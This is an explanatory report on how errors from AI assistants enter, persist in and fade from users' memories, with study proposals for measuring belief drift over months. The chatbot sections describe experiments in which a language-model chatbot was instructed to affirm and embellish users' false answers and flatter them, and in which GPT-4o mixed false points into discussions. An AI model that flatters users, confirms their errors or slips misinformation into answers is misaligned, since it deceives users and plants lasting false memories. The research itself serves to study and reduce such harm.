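The closest laboratory parallel to a mostly accurate assistant is a short story that contains a few false facts among true ones. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read such stories and took a general-knowledge test after a short delay. Readers took both right and wrong answers from the stories. As Rapp and colleagues explain in their review of this research, people who read that Moscow is the capital of Russia do better on that question than people whose story left the fact out, while those who read that it is St Petersburg are more likely to give that answer.

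Some readers also said they had known the wrong answers before reading the story, even when the error was so obvious that they are unlikely to have seen it elsewhere. Researchers have seen this illusion outside fiction. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect*, Begg, Robertson and colleagues (1996) had people study facts before a test, and told some of them to write down only the answers they would have known without studying. Those people wrote down about 20% too many, although Begg and colleagues caution against concluding from this figure alone that people mistake new knowledge for old. More recently, Speckmann and Unkelbach showed 194 people 25 trivia statements, then mixed these with 25 new ones and asked which they had known before the study. According to PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along*, people tended to say they had already known the statements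 they had just been shown, including false ones. Someone who has this illusion about an AI assistant's claim won't think to check the assistant, because the claim no longer seems to have come from it.

As with repeated claims, knowing the right answer beforehand gives little protection. The Conversation's *Writing's power to deceive* describes an experiment in which people took an online general knowledge quiz and rated their confidence in each answer. Two weeks later they read two stories that got some of the same facts wrong, such as one in which a character mentioned in passing that the Indian Ocean was the largest. Although the researchers had warned them that the stories might contain false information, participants did worse on the quiz than they had the first time. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), by Fazio, Barber and colleagues, reports that errors from stories replaced even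 correct answers that people had earlier given with the highest confidence. The effect was equally large whether or not people had known the fact.

Marsh and Fazio tested ways to stop this in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning readers didn't help, and neither did simplifying the prose, which should have left them more attention for noticing errors. Asking readers to look for errors as they read did help, but they still repeated 5% of the errors they had flagged, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study. Rapp and colleagues cite other attempts that failed, such as having people reread the stories or read them more slowly, and these sometimes made readers rely on the errors more.

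The 5% figure shows that an error sometimes persists after a person notices it, which the stock-and-flow model doesn't account for. Including this would change the model's result only a little. The simulated user notices about 0.27 errors a day, and if 5% of those persisted, the eventual number of false beliefs would rise from 20 to just under 22.

Making readers use what they knew worked best. In the first of Rapp and colleagues' own experiments, 28 students read a 19-page story whose characters discussed 16 topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. The researchers had chosen claims that other students judged correctly 92% of the time. Even so, participants made twice as many mistakes on a true-or-false test after reading the inaccurate version of a claim as after reading the accurate one. In later experiments, readers who had to correct the inaccuracies as they read made far fewer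 mistakes. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* found that studying the right answers shortly before reading also helps. Neither method is much use to the gardener, who asked the assistant about hedge spacing because they didn't know the answer.

Readers also draw conclusions from false details. In one experiment, each story contained pairs of misleading references, in separate sentences, that together implied something false. Readers inferred the false claim and later used it on a general-knowledge test. This is some of the only direct evidence that people reason from errors they have accepted, although the researchers wrote the stories so that the misleading references would fit together.

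### False details about events

Research on the misinformation effect mostly concerns things people have seen for themselves. In a classic experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns, summarised by Lommen and colleagues, participants saw pictures of a road accident in which a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers then asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the yield sign. When participants later had to choose between pictures of the two signs, 41% of those who had been asked about the wrong sign chose correctly, compared with 71% of those who had been asked about the right one.

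Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, lists three explanations: the false detail may overwrite the true one, both may survive with the false one easier to recall, or people may remember both but be wrong about where the false one came from.

Memory conformity experiments are closer to a conversation. For *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories*, Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024) recruited 36 pairs of people and had each person watch a silent film at home. In the film, which lasted about six and a half minutes, an electrician stole things while he repaired household appliances. The members of each pair thought they had watched the same film, but eight details differed between their versions. For example, one person saw the electrician put on a red cap and the other saw him put on a black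 one.

Each pair then discussed 12 questions about the film over a video call, with a minute for each. Four were about details that differed, so the partners could misinform each other without knowing it. Finally, each person alone took a 20-question test that covered all eight differing details.

People answered 74% of the questions correctly when they hadn't discussed the detail, but only 38% when their partner had misinformed them about it. The 36 people who objected at least once were correct on 84% of the details they had disputed and 17% of those they had let pass. People who remember a detail clearly are more likely to dispute a wrong version of it, so objecting may not itself have protected their memories.

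Participants took the final test in private, so they can't have given wrong answers to avoid an argument. Kękuś and colleagues suggest that some people came to remember the partner's version as their own, while others thought the partner was right. In related research, up to 58% of the people who gave up a memory that differed from their partner's said they had lacked confidence in it, and about 42% said they had thought their partner knew better. People might more often think an AI assistant knows better, because participants in one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave way to an AI far more often than to another person.

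### The soldiers in Afghanistan

The study of Dutch soldiers is valuable because it took place outside a laboratory and lasted for months. Lommen and colleagues enrolled 249 soldiers before a deployment to Afghanistan and interviewed nearly all of them about two months after they came home. At the end of the interview, the researchers briefly described an invented event, a harmless missile attack on the base on New Year's Eve, including the sound of the explosion and the sight of the gravel afterwards. They asked whether the soldier had experienced it. Eight said they had, and the researchers left them out. Another 213 said they hadn't and answered questions again seven months later, and 55 of them (26%) then reported the attack when it appeared in a list of stressful events.

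The study had no comparison group of soldiers who had never heard about the fictional attack. Reports of the other events on the list also rose between the two surveys, by 10% on average and 19% at most, although nobody had suggested those events in the same way. If reports of the attack would have risen by the average amount anyway, the suggestion accounts for about 16 of the 26 percentage points. The result also rests on a single questionnaire item, which some soldiers may have misread. Those who reported the attack are unlikely to have been thinking of a real one on an earlier deployment, because soldiers on their first deployment were more likely to report it.

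Soldiers with lower scores on a reasoning test were more susceptible, as were those who had been through many stressful events and were also highly agitated. Lommen and colleagues cite a theory that people form a false memory when an event seems plausible, they picture it, and they then mistake its source. A missile attack at a base in Afghanistan and the hedge spacing of 90 centimetres are both plausible, but the attack is much easier to picture.

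People can also remember images they were never shown. After a cargo plane crashed into an Amsterdam apartment building in 1992, Crombag, Wagenaar and van Koppen asked people about television footage of the moment of impact, though no such footage existed. More than half said they had seen it, and some described how the plane hit the building.

### Chatbots that plant false memories

Two experiments have tested chatbots directly. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group then went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which implied something false. One was about a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on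 foot.

Some participants answered these questions on an online form, some through a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and some through a chatbot that used a language model to reply. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If a participant said there was a camera, this chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

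The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted on average. The last two columns give the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Group | Straight away | A week later | Gap straight away | Gap a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 | 16.4 |

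Misleading questions had similar effects in the scripted chatbot and the online form, so the chat format alone made no clear difference. The language-model chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either, presumably because it confirmed people's mistakes and elaborated on them. An ordinary assistant may also confirm and elaborate on an error in a user's question.

Chan and colleagues stress that the number of false memories in the language-model group stayed constant over the week. But the number in the control group nearly doubled, perhaps because the first memory test had exposed people to the false details, so the gap between the two groups shrank by more than a third. People who had talked to the language-model chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was, while confidence in true memories was about the same in every group.

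The second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), looks more like everyday use because some people discussed an article they had read. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how it worked. Each of 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. They were then split at random into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further, two read a summary by GPT-4o, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o. In one summary group and one discussion group, the model mixed false points in with real ones. Everyone was then shown ten points from the original article and five false ones, and said whether each had appeared in it.

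People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that it increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. People who glance at an AI Overview are reading a summary, so the weaker result may be more relevant to a large share of everyday look-ups. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and because participants were tested immediately, it can't show how long any effect lasts.

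The test also measured what people remembered from the article, not whether they believed it. A person could wrongly remember that an article gave a certain figure for shoplifting and still doubt the figure. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* draws a similar distinction for jurors, who may misremember where a detail came from without letting it affect their verdict.

Both teams planted errors at far higher rates than people meet in ordinary use. A fifth of the questions in the robbery experiment were misleading, and a third of the points on the article test were false. Both rates are above any error rate per claim that OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT. A lower rate means that people receive fewer errors, but it doesn't necessarily make each error less likely to enter memory, and might even make it more likely, because people have less reason to be suspicious when errors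 are rare. A bigger difference from ordinary use is that one chatbot had instructions to endorse people's mistakes and the other had instructions to mislead them.

Images may have a stronger effect than words. In another experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, where several of the same researchers work, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos based on edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the unchanged photographs again. This somewhat supports Osler's suggestion that LLM-Otto could form a false memory from a picture his chatbot gave him.

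Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either chatbot experiment in 2026. The nearest follow-up is *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and then wrote a witness statement with GPT's help. The study compared an ordinary GPT with a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. Among people who used the guided version, those who felt they remembered the event clearly tended to remember it better. With the ordinary version, people who felt that way were more inclined to trust what GPT wrote. Some of them asked it for details they might have missed, but GPT hadn't seen the video and could only guess. The study had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether GPT added false memories overall.

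### Which findings apply to facts people look up

The experiments on events apply best when an assistant describes an event the user witnessed, and few everyday questions are about such events. Suppose a team agrees to finish a report by the 12th, and an AI summary of the meeting gives the 14th. A team member who reads the summary without objecting is in much the same position as a participant who saw a red cap and heard a partner call it black.

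For facts the user never witnessed, such as a museum's opening date, the story experiments are a better guide. Their readers often met errors in passing, scattered among truths, and were then tested on the facts themselves. Someone who reads a wrong opening date in a long answer about visiting Kingston is in a very similar position. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons why stories might be more or less harmful than other texts. Readers caught up in a plot may miss errors because they don't call on what they know, but they may also pay little attention to minor facts. Someone who asks an assistant for a date pays attention to that date and expects it to be true, so they could well remember a wrong one better than they would from a story.

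People may make less effort to remember what they can look up again, but story readers also had no obvious reason to memorise the facts and still gave them as answers. The larger uncertainty is how much people remember after months, because Rapp and colleagues tested them within minutes of reading and even *Fact learning* tested them after only two days.

Whether the source is an AI or a human probably matters less. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* had people read a misleading article that supposedly came from either a human or an AI. The article affected their reasoning in both cases. The effects did not differ significantly, but the evidence that they were equal was weak.

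None of these experiments measures the retention rate in the stock-and-flow model, but two give an idea of its size. The suggestion seems to have added about 16 percentage points to the share of soldiers who reported the missile attack, and the language-model chatbot added about 16 points to the share of false details that people accepted a week later. The match is a coincidence, and both figures concern dramatic events. If the user in the model retained 16% of everyday claims instead of 10%, they would eventually hold 32 false beliefs instead of 20. They would also hold about 378 true ones instead of 236 if they retained true claims equally well, which is roughly what *Fact learning* found over two days.

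## Whether errors fade or get corrected

The stock-and-flow model gives false beliefs a half-life of 90 days, a guess that covers both forgetting and correction. The share of a person's beliefs that are false shrinks only if the person forgets errors faster than truths or if something corrects the errors.

### Forgetting true and false details

Nobody appears to have compared how quickly people forget right and wrong details from an AI assistant. The closest evidence on facts comes from *Fact learning*, in which people who read stories were about equally good at retaining the true and misleading information in them, but the study covered only two days.

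Scientific American's *How Long Will a Lie Last?* describes a study that tracked false memories of events for a year and a half. Zhu and colleagues showed 342 people slides of two thefts, then gave them a written account that contradicted 12 of the slides. For example, a thief hid behind a tree in the slides but behind a door in the account. On the first test, people accepted 61% of the true details and 31% of the false ones. On the second, a year and a half later, they accepted 45% and 39%. The increase for false details may not mean that those memories grew stronger, because the second test had a different format, in which the slideshow paused and people said what would happen next. About half of the false memories people had formed at the start survived, the same proportion as for true memories.

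If everyday errors had a half-life of 18 months, then after a year the person in the model would hold 45 false beliefs instead of 19, and the number would eventually level off near 121. The false share would still be 7.8%. But people probably forget a museum date sooner than a theft they watched.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, some false memories might outlast true ones because people store both the exact form of an experience, which fades quickly, and its gist, which lasts. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds that fit this prediction. In *Are false memories more difficult to forget than accurate memories?*, Seamon, Luo and colleagues (2002) used lists of related words, such as "bed" and "rest", which lead people to remember a word that wasn't there, such as "sleep". True and false memories both declined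 with time, though the false ones showed some persistence.

People form false memories of this kind themselves, from the gist of what they saw. A wrong date from an assistant is as exact a detail as the right one, so the theory gives no reason to expect people to remember 1987 longer than 1986. The theory might apply better to a conclusion, such as the gardener's belief that the soil is poor.

### What remains after a correction

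In a typical experiment on the continued influence effect, people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then says there is no evidence against the company. Many readers still agree that the company dumped chemicals and should take responsibility.

Psychologists have two main explanations, which are compatible. One is that people remember both statements but sometimes retrieve only the first. The other is that people build a mental model of the event and don't fully revise it, partly because removing the cause would leave a gap. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the second explanation by giving 435 people the waterworks report and varying whether each statement came from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Credibility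 affected people's later judgements only if they learned the source before, rather than after, reading the statement. This supports the idea that people largely decide what to make of a claim as they read it. It also suggests that someone who accepts an assistant's answer may not discount it if they later hear that the assistant is unreliable on that subject.

Misinformation has little influence, on average, after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was barely distinguishable from zero. *Did he or didn’t he?* tested false accusations against a person and found continued influence in only one of three experiments.

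Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful correction of scientific misinformation. Chan and Albarracín concluded from a meta-analysis that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this result came from pooling two comparisons, one between people who received a correction and people who read only the falsehood, and the other between corrected people and people who never read the falsehood. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the pooling but estimate the effect in the first comparison at 0.39 standard deviations, which means that correction does reduce belief. They also suspect that researchers tend not to publish studies of corrections that failed, in which case 0.39 is too high.

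Everyday errors may be easier to correct than the waterworks story. Hey and colleagues note that a retraction works better if it supplies an alternative explanation, though the retracted claim often keeps some influence even then. Correcting a museum date supplies the alternative automatically, because 1986 replaces 1987. The gardener's error is harder to correct. Telling the gardener the right spacing also explains why the hedge is thin, but the gardener may not make the connection and may go on treating the soil.

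### Confident errors and corrections that wear off

In experiments on general knowledge, people who learn the right answer are more likely to correct errors they made with high confidence than errors they made with low confidence. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. The usual explanation is that people are surprised to be wrong when they felt sure, so they pay more attention to the correction. Another is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, which makes the right answer easier to learn. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports an experiment in which people answered science questions and were given the right answers. Half were retested immediately and the other half after a week. High-confidence errors were still more likely to be corrected after a week, but some of them had come back.

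Prior knowledge also matters when the feedback is wrong. *Memory and truth* reports an experiment in which 24 people answered factual questions, received true or false feedback, and took a final test. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct.

| First answer | After true feedback | After false feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 99% | 69% |
| Wrong | 56% | 2% |

A tourist who knew that the Marley museum opened in 1986 would therefore have a good chance of returning to that date after an assistant said 1987, while a tourist who had guessed 1995 would have almost no chance of arriving at it. This is mildly reassuring about drift in the strict sense, since only the first tourist had a true belief to lose. But in the story experiments, errors replaced even answers that readers had given with high confidence.

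Many corrections wear off within a month. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022), 612 people rated 16 false claims and 16 true ones. Two-thirds of them then read a short explanation of why each claim was false or true. These people believed 11.7% of the false claims immediately afterwards and 27.4% a month later. They had mostly forgotten the correction rather than rejected it. In 57% of the cases where someone believed a false claim after a month, they thought the researchers had told them it was true.

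Forgetting also affected the explanations of true claims. Among claims that people had found about equally uncertain at the start, the false ones had lost 49% of the belief change after a month and the true ones 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Corrections may fade faster outside a study, because participants had to pay attention to each explanation to rate how surprising it was. Costello and colleagues recorded a reduction in conspiracy beliefs that lasted two months, but it followed a tailored conversation. *Combatting rumors around the French election* found that people remembered the details of fact-checking articles less well after a week, though a memory test straight after reading helped them retain more.

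### Two tests of lasting correction

Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing each of them two of four invented news stories about COVID-19, such as one linking coffee to milder symptoms. The researchers had then shown them the same stories again, explained that they had made them up, and given accurate information on the subject. False memories fell from 12% in the first session to 7.25% at follow-up, and the average truth rating fell from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100.

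The 7.25% figure overstates how well the correction worked, because it also counts two stories that each person was seeing for the first time. Averaged over the four stories, people reported false memories of about 9.4% of the corrected stories and 4.9% of the new ones. However, they rated the corrected stories as slightly less true, at 18.9 against 22.1. Some people apparently still remembered the story but stopped believing it, which matters less for drift than a lasting false belief would.

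People were more likely to keep believing the most plausible story, which claimed that programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data. At the end of the follow-up, after being told again that it was false, 22% of people still said they believed it. For ethical reasons, the study had no group that went a week without a correction, so it can't show how much of the overall decline was due to the debriefing.

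*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the second test, which involved 434 women in Delhi who had limited literacy and held at least one false belief about health. Most of them watched a 12-minute AI-made video that rebutted ten such beliefs, for example that vaccines cause infertility. The presenter looked like either a woman from their community or a Western woman, and gave the same script in Hindi. On a scale from −1 (full agreement with the false claims) to +1 (full rejection), scores rose by 0.12 with the local-looking presenter and 0.06 with the Western-looking one. Three weeks later, both groups still scored higher than at the start.

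The researchers report that the video with the local-looking presenter closed 30% of the gap to full rejection on questions the women had answered beforehand, and 16% on new questions about the same beliefs. Both figures compare viewers with women who saw no video, who started with lower scores. Measured from the viewers' own starting scores, the 30% falls to about 15%. After adjusting for the women's earlier scores, the researchers found no evidence of improvement on the new questions.

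The three-week result is also uncertain. The women who saw no video answered only once, so the study can't separate the video's lasting effect from the effect of repeated questioning. Individual women's answers also varied a great deal between sessions (a correlation of 0.24).

### When nobody flags the error

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which claims were false and told people so. Usually nobody points out an assistant's small error, because neither the user nor the company knows that the answer was wrong. The user might still come across the right answer, such as the year 1986 on a sign at the Marley museum, but the sign wouldn't mention the error, so the user would have to notice that it contradicts what they believe. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study of readers, found that corrections worked better when they repeated the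 original error, because this drew attention to the contradiction.

This suggests that the model's loss term should start with the same rate of forgetting for true and false beliefs, and add only a little for correction of the false ones. Cutting the half-life of false beliefs from 90 days to 45 would bring the false share down to 4%, but it would require correcting about a fifth of the person's remaining false beliefs every month. If half of those corrections wore off, the share would be about 5.3%. If people instead learn the truth about only one in 50 of their false beliefs each month, the eventual number of false beliefs falls from 20 to 18, and the false share from 7.8% to 7.2%. One in 50 is a guess, but most people would probably find it hard to name even one such correction from the past month.

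### Remedies and their costs

General warnings are easy to give but do little. Greene and Murphy showed some participants public health posters reminding them that not all news stories are accurate. The posters did not change how well people told true stories from false ones, either immediately or a week later. Greene and Murphy cite another experiment in which warning people about the specific headlines they were about to read made those headlines seem slightly less accurate.

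A warning about a particular subject could help more. For example, an assistant might say, before answering, that it is often wrong about local history. The timing matters because Hey and colleagues found that people used information about a source only if they had it before reading. But if 30% of the assistant's answers on the subject are wrong, a user who ignores 25 of them avoids about seven or eight errors and loses 17 or 18 correct answers.

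Another remedy is to have users judge whether an answer is true before they use it. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites several studies in which checking claims for truth reduced how much misinformation people took in. One of them, *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, used false claims such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Like the correction exercises in the story experiments, truth checking probably works best for people who already know enough to reject a claim. Judging every answer also takes time, and people use assistants to save time.

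Li and colleagues tested two changes to their statistics chatbot. When it always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed, partly because some stopped using it. Shorter answers helped learners spot errors in logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. Shorter answers may not help with a wrong date or dose, since those errors don't involve faulty logic.

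If an assistant hedges on every answer, the user can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Suppose 9% of its answers are wrong and its hedging makes a user reject a fifth of them at random. Out of 100 answers, the user would avoid about two errors and reject about 18 correct answers. Hedging mainly when it was likely to be wrong would work much better, but the assistant could only do this if its confidence tracked its accuracy. Some people already distrust correct answers, which Yazan and colleagues call underreliance. They found that some participants checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

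Asking a second AI system exposes more errors. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 9 questions in 100, and the second is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as pairs of models did on four-option questions. The second assistant would then contradict about six of the first's nine errors. It would also contradict four or five of the first's correct answers, so the user would still have to find out which assistant was right. The two would agree on the remaining two or three errors, which would falsely reassure the user.

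The corrections that researchers have tested are most like notices a company could send after discovering an error. An assistant with a record of past conversations could tell the gardener that the spacing it gave last week was wrong. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested a version of this within a single conversation. A friendly chatbot told 120 people something false, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from the same chatbot, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert. All three reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but people rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 if it had corrected itself and 4.8 if another source had corrected it. The study had no group in which the error went uncorrected, so it can't show whether self-correction preserved trust, raised it or only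 made the loss smaller.

Companies therefore have less reason to fear that admitting errors will drive users away. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original falsehood. But the company has to find the error, work out who received it, and keep records of what people asked, which some users would not want. In the model, if a company discovered a tenth of the errors that a user had missed, it would send that user about one notice a week. Because the effect of a correction fades within a month, the company might have to repeat the important ones.

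Notices could also make the remaining errors more convincing. Greene and Murphy cite a study in which putting warnings on some fake headlines made the others seem more accurate. A user who receives a correction every week might similarly assume that any answer without one has passed a check.

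## How a study could measure drift over months

No study published in 2026 appears to have followed AI users' factual beliefs for more than a month. The closest is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which tested how well 67 people could spot fake news items. Longer or larger studies of AI use measured other things. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) measured loneliness and dependence in 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, for about a year to study their well-being. Other studies described as "longitudinal" are much shorter than a month, such as *Tailored to you*, which lasted five days.

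*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) is closer in subject. Participants learned about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google Search without its AI summaries, kept diaries of what they looked up, and took knowledge tests before and after. But a test on one topic doesn't detect errors on the other topics a person asks about.

### Why drift is hard to see

Errors are rare, but their frequency depends on the assistant. On questions about recent news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found about one error in every 22 questions for Gemini 3 Flash and one in every seven for GPT-5. A survey that asked people only whether they use "AI" would group together people whose assistants have error rates that differ threefold.

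Assistants' answers also change and disappear, so researchers can't find out what an assistant would have answered last year to a question nobody recorded. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that companies don't always announce changes to their models, that an AI Overview vanishes when the user closes the page, and that memory features make answers differ between users. Their project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. Such a record preserves what a typical user might have seen, but not what a chatbot with a memory told a particular person.

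Heavy users differ from light ones in ways that affect what they know. According to *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, people who are more interested in politics, trust the news more and follow more of it also use generative AI more for news. They would probably do better on a political quiz than light users even if AI had taught them nothing. Users also react differently to what they read. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who kept challenging a model until it made something up, and another user who dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

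Asking people about a claim can change what they believe. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, had 128 students read about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu and take a true-or-false test before or after each text. Some test items were false, for instance that Joan took a vow of silence (it was a vow of chastity). When students later had to supply the answers themselves, they gave the false version 13% of the time if the true-or-false test had come before the reading and 19% if it had come after. They gave it 3% of the time for facts the test hadn't covered. The final test came only minutes later, so the effect might fade over months. Still, a rise of 10 to 16 points from a single question would obscure the two-point rise used in the sample-size example below.

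Questions can also protect people, because judging whether a claim is true when they first read it weakens the illusory truth effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that this removed the effect for product claims. The type of question also matters. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier studies of headlines, in which repetition had a larger effect after people rated how funny the headlines were than after they rated how willing they were to share them.

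### What to ask people

To test the belief about the Marley museum, researchers could ask what year it opened and accept "don't know" as an answer. An open question avoids showing anyone the wrong date. The researchers would then ask how confident the person is, from 0 to 100, and where they think they learned it. James and Storm counted an answer as an intrusion only if it matched the specific false version. The same rule would separate the assistant's error, 1987, from ordinary wrong guesses, such as 1995.

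Asking at the start as well as at the end shows what the error replaced:

| First answer | Later answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1987 | The person lost a true belief |
| Don't know | 1987 | The person filled a gap with a false belief |
| 1995 | 1987 | The person swapped one false belief for another that is nearer the truth |
| 1987 | 1987 | The person already believed the error |

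Without a "don't know" option, people in the second row would have to guess, and many would look like those in the third. The confidence rating separates firm beliefs from near guesses, and asking people where they learned the date shows whether they can still trace it to the assistant.

The early questions could still affect the later answers. Researchers can check this by writing facts in matched pairs, equally obscure and on similar subjects. They ask about one fact from each pair, chosen at random, at the start, and about both at the end. If people give the assistant's wrong answer equally often for both, the early questions probably did no harm. If the rates differ, the researchers should estimate the effect of the errors from the facts they did not ask about at the start.

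### Planting harmless errors

A seeded-error study gives researchers the most control. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers write 90 harmless facts, each with a true and a false version, and check that few people know them.
2. For each participant, a computer randomly picks 30 facts to appear in the false version, 30 to appear in the true version and 30 not to appear at all.
3. For a month, participants use an assistant that works normally except on these facts. They come across each chosen fact once, either in reply to a question the researchers set or as a detail in a longer answer.
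4. After one, three or six months, participants answer questions about all 90 facts.
5. The researchers explain every planted error and give the right answer.

The facts that never appeared provide a baseline for how often people would give the true or false version anyway. Since each person is randomly assigned a version of the other facts, any difference beyond that baseline must come from the assistant. The study could estimate how many wrong details people retain, how quickly they forget them, and whether true details last as long. In the stock-and-flow model, these quantities determine whether the false share of a person's beliefs grows. If participants read 20 claims a day, 30 planted errors would make up 5% of the claims they read in a month, which is not far from ordinary error rates.

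The study can't show how often real assistants make such errors or which subjects they affect. Participants may also pay less attention to a question a researcher set than to one they care about, or check the answer less because nothing depends on it.

### Testing people on their own conversations

A log study uses errors that assistants made in real conversations. Users donate their conversation histories, and researchers check the assistant's factual claims. Months after the conversations, each donor answers questions about claims the assistant got right and ones it got wrong. For comparison, similar donors who never asked about those subjects answer the same questions.

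People have already donated their chat histories to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected them from 300 users, with the time of each message and the model that wrote it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, going back to each person's first use of ChatGPT. Because the messages are dated, researchers could test people once on errors they read last week and errors they read a year ago, then estimate how quickly false beliefs fade without having to run the study for a year. They could also check the logs to see whether a user had challenged a wrong answer at the time.

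Finding the errors takes work. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked 50 conversations for factual claims and found them in only 12. Nine of those had at least one error, but 12 conversations are too few to estimate an error rate. The donors in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* averaged 162 conversations each. If a quarter of those contained factual claims, and a tenth of those contained one error each, the average donor would supply about four errors to test.

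Fact-checking also needs human judgement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) scored 12,681 chatbot claims for accuracy from 0 to 100 and found that 4.3% scored 50 or below. But more than half of those scored exactly 50, so counting only scores below 50 as inaccurate would have reduced the share to 2.1%. A drift study that treated the borderline claims as errors would test people on answers that may have been right.

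People who donate their chats may not be typical users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that donors and non-donors used ChatGPT about equally often. But among the Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), those who had used chatbots for longer were more likely to donate, and those who used them more intensely were less likely to. That study let people remove sensitive passages before donating. This is a sensible protection, but people might remove their questions about medicines, where a wrong answer could matter most.

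The main weakness of a log study is that nobody assigned the errors at random. Someone who asks when the Marley museum opened may already know more about Jamaica than a participant who never asked, or may have held a mistaken belief that prompted the question. Assistants also tend to make more errors on obscure subjects, whose details people may find harder to remember. The study could find that people forget wrong answers faster than right ones only because the wrong ones concern more obscure subjects. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally obscure subjects would only partly correct for this.

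### Paying people to use or avoid an assistant

Researchers can use random encouragement to compare AI assistants with other sources. They test everyone's knowledge, offer a random half of them payment for avoiding AI assistants, and test everyone again months later. They compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who ignored the offer, because people who accept it may differ from those who don't. To estimate the effect on people whose behaviour the payment changed, they divide the difference in beliefs between the groups by the difference in the share of each group that avoided AI.

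*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a short version of this is feasible. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 AI services with a browser extension. In the 14-day group, 81% of those who finished had complied fully. That group became less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. The researchers didn't measure factual beliefs.

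Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. This helps in studying drift because the experiment compares the assistant with what people actually use in its place. A knowledge test would show whether participants ended up with more true beliefs, more false ones or both.

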